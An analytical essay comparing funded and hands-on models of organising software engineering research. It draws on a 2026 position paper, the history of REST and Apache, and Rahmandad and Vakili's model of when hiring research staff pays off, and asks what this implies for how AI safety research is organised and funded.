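# Funded and hands-on research in software engineering, and what their balance implies for AI safety research

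## Two ways of running research, and the argument for keeping both

Some scientists who lead research groups spend most of their week raising money and managing staff, while others spend it doing the research. Which is normal depends a good deal on the field. Yue, Jiang and Wang (2026) argue in *Maintaining the Heterogeneity in the Organization of Software Engineering Research* that software engineering research did well for 50 years because it had both kinds of scientist. They fear that the first kind is now crowding out the second.

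Yue and colleagues begin with two imaginary researchers at leading universities. One runs a laboratory of more than 1,000 square metres, employs over 50 people and brings in millions of dollars a year. This researcher has published over 800 papers with more than 100 coauthors and has some 40,000 citations and an h-index of 110, meaning 110 papers with at least 110 citations each. The other works with a handful of collaborators and doctoral students and seeks money only when a project needs it. This second researcher has published about 100 papers, most of them alone or with one or two coauthors, and has 8,000 citations and an h-index of 40. Yue and colleagues expect most readers to think the head of the big laboratory is the better scientist, but they say this is not necessarily true. The figures they invented support this point, since the big laboratory's papers average about 50 citations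 each and the small group's about 80.

The big laboratory follows the funded model, in which the lead scientist raises money, hires staff and oversees their work, often without doing any of the research. The small group follows the hands-on model, in which the lead scientist does much of the research personally, trains a few students and needs only modest funding. Yue and colleagues take the distinction from Hazhir Rahmandad and Keyvan Vakili, who built a mathematical model of when each arrangement is worthwhile. Fields usually favor one model. The funded model prevails in biology and engineering, and the hands-on model in mathematics, physics, the social sciences, the humanities and management. Software engineering is unusual, by this account, because it has had both.

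### Software engineering research and AI safety research

Software engineering research studies how to specify, design, test, secure and maintain software, and how people work together on these tasks. The name "software engineering" caught on after a NATO conference in 1968. Software projects of the time chronically overran, the results were unreliable and maintenance kept getting more expensive, as Spinellis and Kotti (2026) recount in *Awakening*, a short history of the field with proposals for its future. The research was never confined to universities. At a 1975 meeting on reliable software that researchers often call "ICSE-0", 22 of the 53 papers came from industry and four from government.

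The field now has three general conferences, which matter because computer scientists publish much of their best work at peer-reviewed conferences. The International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) has the broadest scope. Its *Call for Papers* for 2027 divides the subject into nine areas, including testing, architecture, and the human and social side of programming. Two of the nine cover the use of AI to build software and the engineering of systems that contain AI. The conference on the Foundations of Software Engineering (FSE) is for researchers, practitioners (people whose job is to build or run software) and educators. The Automated Software Engineering conference (ASE) concentrates, according to its *Call for Papers*, on automating the analysis, design, testing and maintenance of large systems.

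These conferences are hard to get into. ICSE accepted 321 of the 1,469 research papers it received for 2026, or about 22%. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) counted 382 research papers across all three conferences in 2018 and 769 in 2025, when 54.7% of them were about AI or made central use of it. Ranking systems also draw researchers to these venues. *Future of Software Engineering Research* (Di Penta, Blincoe and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the field's professional society, quotes a researcher who complains that rankings create an artificial gap between the "top venues" and everything else.

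AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Some researchers test models for dangerous abilities before release. Others try to train models to behave as intended, understand their internal workings, or catch bad behaviour once they are in use. The closest thing to a common reference work is Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis with over 100 contributing experts that covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. An earlier instalment, the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), covered technical safeguards and how developers manage risk. The field therefore includes organisational and policy questions as well as engineering.

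### How a grant works

A grant is money that a funder gives for a public purpose without buying anything for itself. This is roughly the legal definition in the US National Science Foundation (NSF)'s *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide* (2024), which distinguishes a grant from a "cooperative agreement", where the agency stays substantially involved in the work. Formally, the university applies on behalf of the scientist who leads the project, called the principal investigator. Under the rules in *Recipient Staff*, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the principal investigator has the authority to direct the project and is responsible for its proper conduct and its reports. The doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians who work under a principal investigator are the research staff. Both models have principal investigators, but they spend their time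 differently in each.

An application to the National Science Foundation goes first to a program officer, who checks that it is complete and usually sends it to outside experts. Under the criteria in NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, they judge its intellectual merit (whether it could advance knowledge) and broader impacts (whether it could benefit society). The agency then weighs their views along with other considerations, which can include whether a high-risk project could transform its field, and tries to respond within six months. For fiscal year 2024, the agency expected to receive more than 46,500 proposals and make about 12,900 awards.

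Grants in computing are smaller than the portrait of the big laboratory might suggest. A typical project in NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* programme, which covers research on software, costs $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years, with a ceiling of $1 million in total. A principal investigator who wanted $2 million a year from grants of that size would need about eight to 13 of them at once. Each grant needs its own proposal and eventually runs out, so the investigator might stop writing code to keep up with the fundraising.

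### The argument, premise by premise

Yue and colleagues wrote a four-page position paper and collected no data of their own. They were answering ICSE's *Call for Position Papers* for a workshop on the future of the field, held with the 2026 conference in Rio de Janeiro. The organisers deliberately set a low bar for acceptance. They promised a light review for coherence and reasonable argument, and said nobody would lose a place because reviewers disagreed with the ideas. The call repeated a list of complaints about the field, including that software engineering research "is no longer about interesting ideas". The paper therefore joined an already gloomy discussion, and its argument needs evidence from elsewhere.

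1. Software engineering needs both models. Yue and colleagues give two reasons. One is mixed parentage: the engineering side of the subject, with its large systems, suits big funded teams, while formal methods (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) came from mathematics and logic and brought the hands-on habit along. Management and the social sciences contributed the study of projects and teams. The other reason comes from Fred Brooks, who argued in 1987 that no single technique or management method would by itself improve software productivity tenfold, because software is complex, has to conform to the systems around it, keeps changing and cannot be seen. If no universal solution exists, the field should not settle on one way of looking for solutions. Yue and colleagues admit that Brooks did not make this last step. Brooks was writing about how to build software,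 and they carry the point over to how to organise research.

2. Small teams open new directions, and large teams develop existing ones. For this they rely on a 2019 study in *Nature* by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, and they add an example from their own field. REST is a set of principles for how programs exchange data over the web. Roy Fielding worked it out mostly with one other person, the doctoral adviser Dick Taylor, and larger teams in universities and companies later refined, standardised and scaled it.

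3. The funded model is becoming dominant. Universities judge academics heavily by the money they bring in, so junior faculty pick topics that funding agencies like over ones they know or care about. Evaluators also like results they can count, which favours quick, incremental papers with questions cut to fit the next deadline. Tougher competition at the three conferences makes everyone more cautious still. The outcome is a loop in which funded work yields papers and papers yield more funding, and small groups fall behind.

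4. Dominance does harm. Training suffers first, because a principal investigator with a large project to deliver treats doctoral students as project staff when they should be apprentices. A student may spend four years optimising a few algorithms without learning to frame a research problem. Variety of method goes next, since a group with funders to satisfy prefers methods that are sure to produce something. And lead scientists who have not touched a production system in ten years lose contact with practice, so their groups solve elegant problems that nobody has.

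The conclusion is that researchers in the field should act to keep the hands-on model alive.

The main example of the harm to variety is action research, in which an investigator works inside an organisation to solve a real problem and studies the result. A standard textbook chapter of 2008 listed it among five major empirical methods for software engineering. Yue and colleagues now call it all but extinct, and they ask readers when they last saw an action research paper in the main track of ICSE, FSE or ASE. They attribute the decline to risk, because a team can work with a company for two years and come away with no useful solution, while a team that analyses data from online code repositories can be fairly sure of a paper. They say research on estimating the cost of developing software has also been nearly dead for 20 years, although the systems that companies build have changed enormously.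 To illustrate a problem with training, they report that an ICSE reviewer asked one of them what "architecture tactics" were, although the term is basic to software architecture.

The third premise is worded more confidently than its evidence supports. Yue and colleagues give no count of laboratories, grants or papers over time. They quote four answers from a survey the workshop's organisers ran beforehand. One respondent wants bolder research questions, another wants quality over quantity, and another wants a slower pace for students. Only the fourth mentions funding, naming failed bids for large grants as the greatest source of stress. The survey had 280 respondents, and according to *How Software Engineering Research Overlooks Local Industry* (2026) they were mainly tenured faculty from Europe, most with over 11 years of experience. The survey is therefore a weak guide to what doctoral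 students experience.

The argument also has a gap between its premises. The claim about originality is about team size, whereas the claims about funding and training are about what the lead scientist does. Yue and colleagues treat team size and the leader's role as the same thing. They often go together, but the leader of a big team may still do experiments, and a large grant can support just two researchers.

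Yue and colleagues say in a closing disclaimer that they oppose neither model and think neither is better. They add that at least one of them runs a laboratory partly on the funded model and that, in their experience, both can work well in the same laboratory. Their thesis is about the mix of the two models, so showing that big funded groups do excellent work would not refute it. Evidence that the hands-on model is not in decline, or that a field loses little without it, would count against the thesis. They never say how much of each model a healthy field should have, which makes it hard to tell when a field has too much of one.

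The essay describes two possible futures. In the bleak one, hands-on research disappears and research comes to resemble an assembly line, producing papers that combine one existing technique with another. In the better one, hands-on research survives, partly because researchers come to see its value and partly because money gets scarcer. Research budgets are shrinking in the major economies, and funders tend to give to people who already have grants, so many scientists may end up without substantial funding and have to do the work themselves. This is a little inconsistent with the rest of the essay, which treats concentrated funding as the threat to hands-on research.

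Spinellis and Kotti, also at the workshop, share the complaint about shallow, countable papers but propose the opposite remedy. They think the important systems have become too large for small research groups to study. Their example is Google, which has reported two billion lines of code and more than 25,000 developers, far more than one student can grasp in a three- or four-year doctorate. They call for larger teams, long partnerships with companies and much more money, and they dismiss "toy funding for solving toy problems" as waste.

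### The extra premise that AI safety requires

Yue and colleagues do not mention AI safety anywhere. Carrying their argument over is an inference that they do not make, and it needs a fifth premise:

5. AI safety research resembles software engineering research in the respects on which the first four premises depend.

That combines several claims. AI safety would have to draw on disciplines with different research habits and face problems that no one technique will solve. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary by a digital-policy project, offers at least a hint of the latter. It reports that layered safeguards will be necessary and that tests before release do not always predict how a system behaves in use. Small teams would also have to be a source of new directions in AI safety, and large funded groups would have to be displacing them.

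The fields may differ most in their contact with practice. In software engineering, the worry is that professors have drifted away from industry. In AI safety, a few companies and grantmakers (foundations, funds and public bodies that pay for other people's research) support most of the work, and some of those companies build the systems under study. CADE's summary notes that developers often keep control of key information. Whichever model they follow, a safety researcher at such a company may have closer contact with practice than any professor, and one outside may have very little. The labels also need some care in AI safety, because the head of a safety team at an AI company applies for no grants but may manage 50 people or spend the day running experiments.

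## Who pays, who chooses the question, and who does the work

"Funded" and "hands-on" are each shorthand for several facts about a research group. The funded laboratory, as Yue and colleagues describe it, combines outside money, topics picked to suit funders, a leader who mostly oversees, a large staff and little contact with working software. A group can have some of these traits without the others, so it is clearer to ask five separate questions:

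- Who pays for the research?
- Who chooses the problem?
- Does the lead scientist do the research personally?
- How large is the team?
- Do the researchers also build or run the systems they study?

REST, the essay's example of small-team work, is a good test case because the people involved have written at length about how it came about and who paid for it.

### What REST says

REST (Representational State Transfer) is an architectural style, meaning a set of constraints on how the parts of a system may interact. Many different systems can follow it. In *Representational State Transfer (REST)*, a chapter of his doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Irvine, Fielding (2000) started with no constraints and added them one at a time.

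He began by separating the client, such as a Web browser, from the server that stores the data, so that people could change either one without rewriting the other. Then he made communication stateless, which means each request must include everything the server needs to process it, because the server keeps no record of earlier requests. This lets the server free memory quickly and makes it easier to recover from failures, but some data has to be sent repeatedly. Servers must also mark each response as cacheable or not, so that the client can determine whether it may reuse a saved copy. Reusing copies reduces network traffic, but a copy may be out of date.

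REST's distinguishing constraint is its uniform interface, under which all components communicate in the same general way whatever the application. The interface depends on resources, and a resource is anything that someone can name, such as "today's weather in Los Angeles". Formally, a resource is a function M(t) that gives a set of equivalent values for each time t. The values may change and the set may be empty, but the meaning of the mapping must stay the same. For example, "the authors' preferred version" of a paper may be a different text next year, while "the paper published in the proceedings of conference X" will stay the same. These are two resources, even if both currently lead to the same text.

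As a result, a Web address can stay the same while the page, the software and the computer behind it all change. The client receives a representation of the resource, such as an HTML page or an image, rather than the resource itself. The representation arrives in a message that describes its own format, and the user moves on by following the links in it. A uniform interface is less efficient than one built for a particular application, but Fielding accepted the lower efficiency because the uniform interface suited the Web's most common use.

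The last two constraints are simpler. Each component may interact only with the layer next to it, so operators can add firewalls and shared caches without affecting anything else. The other constraint, which is optional, lets servers send programs for the client to run.

### REST on each of the five questions

Fielding came to the Web in 1993 and wrote tools for it, including a code library that more than 600 independent developers were using within a year. He then helped write the Web's technical standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets standards for the Internet. According to *Experience and Evaluation*, another chapter of the dissertation, he developed the first version of REST between October 1994 and August 1995, while drafting specifications for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange pages. *Reflections on the REST Architectural Style* (Fielding,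 Taylor and colleagues, 2017) describes REST as a by-product of his work on HTTP with Henrik Frystyk Nielsen, of the physics laboratory CERN and the World Wide Web Consortium. The two men needed a model of how a good Web application should behave so that they could check proposed changes to HTTP against it.

In the dissertation's *Acknowledgments*, Fielding states that two US military organizations, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force Research Laboratory, sponsored the research "in large part". An earlier DARPA contract with the university ran from June 1994 to January 1998, which includes the months when he wrote the first version. Its final report, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Research in Advanced Environments* (2001), lists the HTTP specifications among the team's accomplishments, along with tools for testing programs, designing user interfaces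 and coordinating developers. Fielding and colleagues write that DARPA's funding went beyond what the National Science Foundation typically offers. So the essay's example of hands-on research came out of a well-funded group.

Fielding nevertheless chose the problem himself. He writes that the work would never have been possible without the freedom to pursue his own interests, and he largely credits his adviser, Dick Taylor, for that freedom. DARPA did not ask for quarterly proof that the work served the project's main goals, and its money widened his choices by paying for the travel that standards work required. Students still had to present their progress every three or four months to a blunt audience from the project's other institutions, and they were under pressure to produce substantial software that companies could try out. The university was less patient than DARPA and had trouble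 understanding why a doctorate was taking close to ten years. This account comes from people recalling their own success 17 years after publication, so it is weak evidence of how often generous funding on loose terms leads nowhere.

Whether the leader did the research depends on who counts as the leader. Taylor supervised the students and was the first-named author of the DARPA contract's final report, so he is more likely than Fielding to have been the principal investigator. Fielding, formally a student on a funded project, developed the model and wrote much of the standards. The project's formal structure resembles the funded model, but Fielding received the kind of apprenticeship that Yue and colleagues expect that model to destroy.

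Team size is hard to pin down. The essay's count of two, Fielding and Taylor, leaves out Nielsen, who worked with Fielding on the protocol from which REST emerged. Fielding also thanks researchers, standards engineers and the consortium's staff for "countless discussions". Very few people wrote down the abstraction, but it described a Web architecture that Fielding attributes to the work of dozens of volunteer developers.

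The question of who does the work has the clearest answer. Fielding helped found the Apache project, which makes Web server software, and wrote core parts of its HTTP code. His research problems came from software already in use. When he joined the standards work, programs that cached pages, relayed requests or crawled the Web automatically were already common, but the Web's architecture did not account for them. REST also helped him spot bad designs. For example, some sites tracked users by putting their identity into every Web address, which made shared caches useless and caused problems when a user passed an address on.

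This closeness to working systems probably explains more about REST than the team's size does. It also made the work hard to publish. Reviewers for the 1999 FSE conference rejected the first paper, and one wrote that its originality was "quite low". The version that ICSE accepted in 2000 used six years of standards development and several dozen working systems as evidence, with no survey or statistical analysis.

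### Cases that fit neither label

Suppose a foundation gives a mathematician $5 million over ten years with no conditions, and the mathematician hires nobody. This research is funded, but in every other respect it is hands-on. It should cause none of the damage that Yue and colleagues describe, because the mathematician has no staff to manage and no funder to please. Their objection must therefore be to what usually comes with the money, such as proposals, deliverables and a payroll.

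Even a funder with a mission may give researchers a lot of freedom in what they study. Stokes recounts in *Completing the Bush Model*, a talk on science policy, that a *Fortune* reporter at a 1948 American Physical Society meeting found that the Office of Naval Research had supported 80% of the papers. The Defense Department was building ties with universities on the theory that pure research eventually produces technology, so no one could tell from the navy's funding whether a paper's subject was naval.

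Apache is a large software project that runs on volunteers and has no grant. Its leaders wrote code and had no staff to pay. Development of the most popular Web server had stalled after its author left the University of Illinois in mid-1994, and many people who ran websites had written their own fixes. Fielding and seven others set up a project to combine them. They gave the server a modular design, so a core group could look after the basic platform while a wider community added features independently. This spared them much of the management that a large team usually needs. By July 2000, more than 65% of the public websites in a survey were using Apache. On his homepage, Fielding calls it the best general-purpose server "that money can't buy". The volunteers still needed income from somewhere, and Fielding himself was a doctoral student on DARPA-sponsored research.

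In a third kind of case, a company engineer might notice that the same fault keeps bringing down a service, decide to find out why and write a tool to prevent it. The engineer chooses the problem and does the work, without a grant proposal. This is practitioner-led work because a practitioner started it to solve a practical problem. Such work need not follow the hands-on model, since a manager who assigned 30 programmers to the same fault would also be leading it. Stokes gives a real example from another field, Irving Langmuir, who became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured. Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and the research also led to valuable patents for the company. An employer can be as generous as DARPA was to Fielding, but it can also cancel the project or keep the results secret.

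### Two older distinctions

Research policy has well-known categories that are easy to confuse with these. In *The New Production of Knowledge*, Gibbons, Limoges and colleagues (1994) argued that a new way of producing knowledge was emerging alongside the traditional one. In the traditional way, which they called Mode 1, an academic community sets and solves problems within a discipline, and other specialists judge the results. In Mode 2, the problem comes from a practical setting. People from different fields and organisations form a temporary team, often with money from several sources, and disband when they have solved the problem. Peer review continues, but the reviewers include a wider range of people with a stake in the problem, as Gibbons (2000) explains in *Mode 2 society and the emergence of context-sensitive science*.

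Mode 1 and Mode 2 differ mainly in who sets the problem and who judges the answer. A 50-person laboratory that writes for other academics works in Mode 1, and so does a lone mathematician. REST began in something close to Mode 2, among volunteers and engineers who judged ideas partly by whether the software ran. It then went to academic reviewers, who wanted a different kind of novelty. Gibbons and colleagues name computer science among the fields that arose from practical needs and later settled into Mode 1, which fits the REST paper's first reception rather well.

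Mode 2 also had a mixed reception. In *'Mode 2' Revisited*, Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons acknowledge that some scholars found the argument simplistic or banal, and that policy analysts doubted the evidence for the trends or thought them old. The concept also combined too many claims. *Re-thinking new knowledge production*, a literature review by Hessels and van Lente, recommends separating its five main claims and investigating each one. *Modes of knowledge production*, a study of academic science in the UK, provides some evidence that the claims don't always hold together, since it found that Mode 1 methods remained influential even where research had to meet demands from outside academia. The claims combined in "funded" and "hands-on" should also be separated and investigated individually.

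Stokes defined his category, use-inspired basic research, by the researcher's motive. Vannevar Bush, who directed US wartime research, had taught policymakers to think of basic and applied science as opposites. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes replaced that single scale with two questions: whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding, and whether the researcher has a use in mind. Niels Bohr sought only to understand the structure of the atom. Thomas Edison wanted commercial lighting and did not stop to investigate an odd effect in a heated filament that might have led him to the electron. Louis Pasteur wanted both understanding and use, and founded much of microbiology while working on spoiled wine and diseased silkworms. REST arguably belongs with Pasteur's work, since Fielding was looking for general principles of network design and also had a protocol to repair. A researcher's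 motive does not determine who should pay or how many people should take part. Edison had a staff at Menlo Park, and a theorist with no practical aims can be as hands-on as anyone.

### What each premise depends on

| Case | Who pays | Who chooses the problem | Does the leader do the research? | Team size | Do they build or run the systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The essay's big laboratory | Outside funders | The leader, with an eye on funders | No | Over 50 | Rarely, according to the essay |
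| The essay's small group | Modest grants when needed | The leader | Yes | A handful | Not stated |
| REST | Largely DARPA and the US Air Force | Fielding | Fielding did; Taylor supervised | Two by the essay's count, with many contributors | Yes |
| Mathematician with an unconditional grant | A foundation | The mathematician | Yes | One | No |
| Apache | No grant | The volunteers | Yes | Large | Yes |
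| Company engineer | The employer | The engineer | Yes | One | Yes |

The claim that software engineering needs both funded and hands-on research is mostly about who chooses problems and who does the work. If no single technique will solve the field's difficulties, the field needs people who are free to pursue different techniques. Its mathematical side also needs leaders who still do mathematics themselves. Team size matters here only because some systems are too big for a few people to build.

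The claim that small teams open new directions is only about team size. REST is weaker evidence for it than Yue and colleagues suppose, because Fielding's freedom and his daily contact with Web software could explain the result just as easily.

Who pays is central to the claim that the funded model is taking over, but a rise in grant income would not be enough to prove it. Grants would also have to change what researchers study or keep lead scientists from doing research, and DARPA's funding did neither in Fielding's case.

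Each supposed harm depends on a different factor. Poor training depends on whether the leader does the research, a narrower range of methods depends on who pays and who chooses the question, and irrelevant problems depend on whether researchers have contact with real systems. Action research, whose decline Yue and colleagues lament, requires that contact by definition, but a large grant could pay for it.

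For AI safety, the comparison with software engineering has to hold separately for who pays, who chooses the question, and who does the work. It looks weakest where access to the systems depends on who pays. Fielding could take government money and study the Web from a university because its protocols were public and he could help write its server software. A safety researcher outside the leading AI companies may have no comparable access to those companies' systems.

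## When hiring research staff pays off

*Explaining Heterogeneity in the Organization of Scientific Work* (Rahmandad and Vakili, 2019) presents the model behind the labels "funded" and "hands-on". The model is meant to explain why academics with similar institutions and incentives organise their research so differently across fields. The scientist in the model tries to publish as much as possible. Doctoral students and postdocs can do some of the research, but the scientist has to spend time raising money for them and advising them, which leaves less time for research. Hiring pays off only if the staff contribute more research than the scientist gives up to fund and advise them.

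### The rule for hiring

Three numbers decide whether to hire:

- r_p is the productivity of one staff member relative to the scientist.
- t_a is the share of the scientist's time that it takes to advise one staff member.
- t_f is the share of the scientist's time that it takes to raise the money for one staff member.

Suppose each staff member is half as productive as the scientist (r_p = 0.5) and takes up 10% of the scientist's time for advice (t_a = 0.1) and another 10% for fundraising (t_f = 0.1). The scientist loses 20% of their own output and gains 50% from the staff member, so hiring is worthwhile. If staff were only a tenth as productive as the scientist, the scientist would lose 20% to gain 10% and should work alone. In general, hiring is worthwhile when r_p is greater than t_a + t_f. Staff can therefore be much less productive than the scientist and still be worth hiring, if they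 take up little of the scientist's time.

Research also needs equipment, and raising money for equipment takes time too. Rahmandad and Vakili, in *Modeling Heterogeneity in the Organization of Scientific Work*, the paper's online appendix, combine labour and equipment like this:

Output = (T_r + r_p × P)^α × E^(1 − α)

T_r is the share of time that the scientist spends doing research, P is the number of staff and E is the amount of equipment. The exponent α is labour's share in producing research, and 1 − α is equipment's share. (The appendix also multiplies labour by the scientist's own productivity, but this cancels out when comparing two ways of working.) The scientist's time has to cover everything:

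T_r + (t_a + t_f) × P + t_e × E = 1

Here t_e is the share of time that it takes to fund one unit of equipment.

The formula multiplies labour by equipment, so a scientist who lacks either publishes nothing and has to divide their time between the two. If x is the share of time that goes to equipment, output is proportional to (1 − x)^α × x^(1 − α), which is largest when x = 1 − α. In the appendix's base case α is 0.8, so the scientist spends 20% of their time raising money for equipment and 80% obtaining labour. This split holds under both models, so even the hands-on scientist spends a fifth of their time on fundraising.

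The scientist then has to decide how to get the most labour out of that 80%. An hour of the scientist's own research yields one hour of labour, and an hour spent funding and advising staff yields r_p / (t_a + t_f) hours. Both rates are constant, so the scientist should put the whole 80% into whichever activity has the higher rate. For example, suppose r_p = 0.5 and t_a + t_f = 0.2. A scientist who works alone gets 0.8 units of labour, one who hires two people and keeps 40% of the time for research gets 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4, and one who hires four people and does no research gets 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. Splitting the time does as well as the best alternative only when r_p equals t_a + t_f, because all splits then yield the same amount.

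If hiring yields more output than working alone, the best number of staff is α / (t_a + t_f). In the base case, all three time requirements are 0.1, so the best number is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Equipment is the same either way, so a scientist with staff produces (r_p / (t_a + t_f))^α times as much as one working alone. This ratio is 2.5^0.8, or about 2.1, when r_p = 0.5, and 0.5^0.8, or about 0.57, when r_p = 0.1.

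| | Works alone | Hires staff with r_p = 0.5 | Hires staff with r_p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Time doing research | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Time advising | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Time raising money | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Units of labour | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Output relative to working alone | 1 | 2.1 | 0.57 |

The scientist with four staff does no research, which is even more extreme than the big laboratory that Yue and colleagues imagine. Rahmandad and Vakili also tried a version in which only the scientist can design the studies. The funded scientist then sets aside a fixed share of time for design but still has staff carry out all the studies, which sounds more like a real laboratory head.

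Even in the favourable case, five people produce only 2.1 times as much as one. Hiring gives the scientist the longest list of publications, but it may not be the best use of five people.

### A community that copies and experiments

Real scientists don't know the value of r_p, and few decide whether to take on a student by solving equations. Rahmandad and Vakili therefore simulated 100 scientists who know none of the parameters. They start with random choices of staff, equipment and research time, and adjust them over 1,000 periods by simple rules. If a scientist's output falls after a change, the scientist reverses it. The further scientists lag behind the most productive one, the more likely they are to try something new. Those with above-average output make small random changes, and those with below-average output copy the community's average.

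The community moved towards the funded model with r_p = 0.5 and towards the hands-on model with r_p = 0.1. The shift was fast at first and then slowed, because the laggards had caught up and random changes rarely helped.

Rahmandad and Vakili offer this modest result only as an illustration. All 100 scientists have the same parameters, which made a lasting mix unlikely. But the simulation suggests how the trend that worries Yue and colleagues could arise without any pressure from universities or funding agencies. If staff become more productive or money becomes easier to raise, scientists who hire will publish more, others will copy them, and hands-on groups could dwindle. Evidence that the funded model is spreading would therefore not be enough to show that bad incentives are responsible.

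### Differences between fields

The model predicts that fields with productive, affordable staff will have more funding and train more students. The appendix gives averages for US research universities, compiled from National Science Foundation data for 2014 and 2015:

| Field | Funding per faculty member per year | PhD graduates per faculty member per year | Articles per faculty member per year |
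|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | $1,239,000 | 0.45 | 2.92 |
| Physical sciences | $1,082,000 | 0.51 | 3.78 |
| Engineering | $992,000 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Computer science | $780,000 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Social sciences | $155,000 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Psychology | $135,000 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Mathematical sciences | $129,000 | 0.35 | 0.79 |

Life scientists have nearly ten times as much funding as mathematicians. Equipment can account for only a little of this gap, since it makes up just 1% to 5% of research costs in every field listed.

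Computer science, which includes much of software engineering research, has the money and students of a funded field, but its article output doesn't fit the pattern. It has six times the funding of mathematics but publishes hardly any more articles per person, probably because computer scientists publish so much at conferences, which a count of articles may miss. The physical sciences are also hard to classify. Yue and colleagues list physics among the hands-on fields, but the broad category that contains it has over $1 million in funding per faculty member.

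These averages are consistent with the model but are only a weak test of it. A field may be well funded because its staff are productive, or because legislators care about disease and readily fund medical research. Both would favour hiring, the first by raising r_p and the second by lowering t_f, and we can't distinguish between them using the averages alone.

Rahmandad and Vakili found somewhat more direct evidence in an earlier survey of US faculty that recorded how they spent their time. In engineering, the life sciences, the other sciences and psychology, faculty with research funding published more when they spent more hours advising students, while those without funding published only slightly more. In the social sciences, the humanities and management, advising made little difference to output with or without funding. Psychology's result is surprising because the field has about as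 little money as mathematics but follows the pattern of the laboratory sciences. These are all correlations, and a talented scientist may attract good students and large grants while publishing a lot for other reasons.

Studies with much larger datasets also suggest that staff matter. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (2022) covers 78,802 faculty at 262 American universities from 2008 to 2017. It attributes the effect of prestige on output to prestigious universities' greater supply of funded graduate students and postdocs. It also separates fields where people normally work in groups from those where they normally work alone. According to Higher Ed Dive's summary, individual productivity was similar across fields, but group productivity was higher. In biomedicine, *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (Sattari, Bae and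 colleagues, 2022) likewise concludes that NIH funding stimulates research by supporting the teams that do it.

### What happens when staff are unexpectedly absent

A better test would take staff away from some scientists at random and measure the effect on their publications. Staff absences caused by visa delays, illness and family emergencies are fairly close to random, because the scientist does not choose them.

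In the worked example with r_p = 0.5, losing one of the four staff cuts labour from 2.0 units to 1.5. The scientist can then spend the 10% of their time that went to advising that person on research, which brings labour up to 1.6 and leaves output about 16% lower than before. If r_p = 0.1 and the university pays a student's salary, the student contributes 0.1 units of labour but takes up 0.1 of the scientist's time in advice, so the student's absence makes no difference. The model therefore predicts that absences will hurt funded groups much more than hands-on ones.

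Rahmandad and Vakili sent a questionnaire to all faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Virginia Tech. It asked for up to three occasions between 1996 and 2016 when a doctoral student, postdoc or technician was away for more than two months, or arrived much later than planned, for an unforeseeable reason. For each occasion, the scientist gave the reason for the absence, its length, who was paying the person, and roughly how many staff and how much research money the group had. Rahmandad and Vakili report that the absences had causal effects on research output, and that these effects differed between the two models as they had predicted.

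This is the most persuasive evidence for the model because it does not depend on comparing biologists with historians, but it has weaknesses. In their questionnaire, Rahmandad and Vakili asked for the "most notable" instances, and a professor may remember an absence because the work suffered. Some of the events were 20 years old. An illness can also slow someone down for months before they leave, which makes the later absence look less harmful than it was. Rahmandad and Vakili evidently saw this problem, since they asked whether the cause of the absence had affected the person's performance beforehand.

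### How realistic the assumptions are

The claim that a scientist should go to one extreme depends on each additional staff member being as useful as the last. If the fifth student were much less useful than the first, a scientist might do best to hire a few people and then return to hands-on research.

Biology provides some support for the assumption. *Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) counted the staff of 398 principal investigators in the UK and the papers they published over five years. Groups published roughly 10.1 papers plus 1.9 for each member besides the principal investigator. A straight line fitted the data about as well as a curve, so there was no sign that big groups became inefficient.

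On these figures, an extra person adds about a fifth as many papers as a scientist with no staff would publish. Leaders of larger groups have presumably already given up some research time to run them, so the 1.9 papers are a net gain and hiring increases total output. Treating the result as r_p = 0.19 and comparing it with the base case's threshold of 0.2 would count that lost time twice. The estimate is rough, because better scientists may attract bigger groups and the average paper had 9.3 authors, many of them probably from other laboratories.

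The model also treats fundraising as time lost to research. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) presents evidence against this. When scientists spent an hour less on fundraising, their research time did not change, whereas other duties did cut into research. One explanation is that writing a proposal is partly research. The paper cites an earlier survey in which scientists said 38% of their fundraising effort involved meaningful science. If that share of t_f counted as research in the base case, the threshold for hiring would fall from 0.2 to about 0.16. The model may therefore make hiring look slightly worse than it is.

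Scientists' salaries give them only a weak reason to maximise publications. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) surveyed professors at about 150 research-intensive US institutions and found that differences in research output accounted for little of the variation in earnings. Promotion is probably a stronger incentive. In *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion*, Pickett and Savala (2022) followed geography professors at 74 US departments and found that promotion committees made only a slight adjustment for the size of a professor's research group. A professor with four productive students therefore gets nearly full credit for papers that five people wrote.

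The model does not account for the quality of the papers. In the British data, larger groups published more papers, but citations per paper hardly rose with group size. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (2022), which analyzed more than 16 million papers, is more troubling for the funded model. It found that hierarchical teams raised the productivity of the people at the top and lowered it for the people beneath them. Their work was also less novel, and it received more citations in the short term but had less influence in the long term. These differences appeared even when the same person worked in teams of the same size. A scientist who follows the hiring rule could therefore contribute less even while publishing twice as many papers.

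The model also leaves out the money a funder spends on staff. A big group can therefore be the right choice for the scientist, who spends time rather than money on staff, but a poor one for the funder. Cook and colleagues concluded that British biology would get more papers by funding more principal investigators with small groups, unless a student or postdoc cost less than a fifth as much as a principal investigator.

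### What would justify keeping both models

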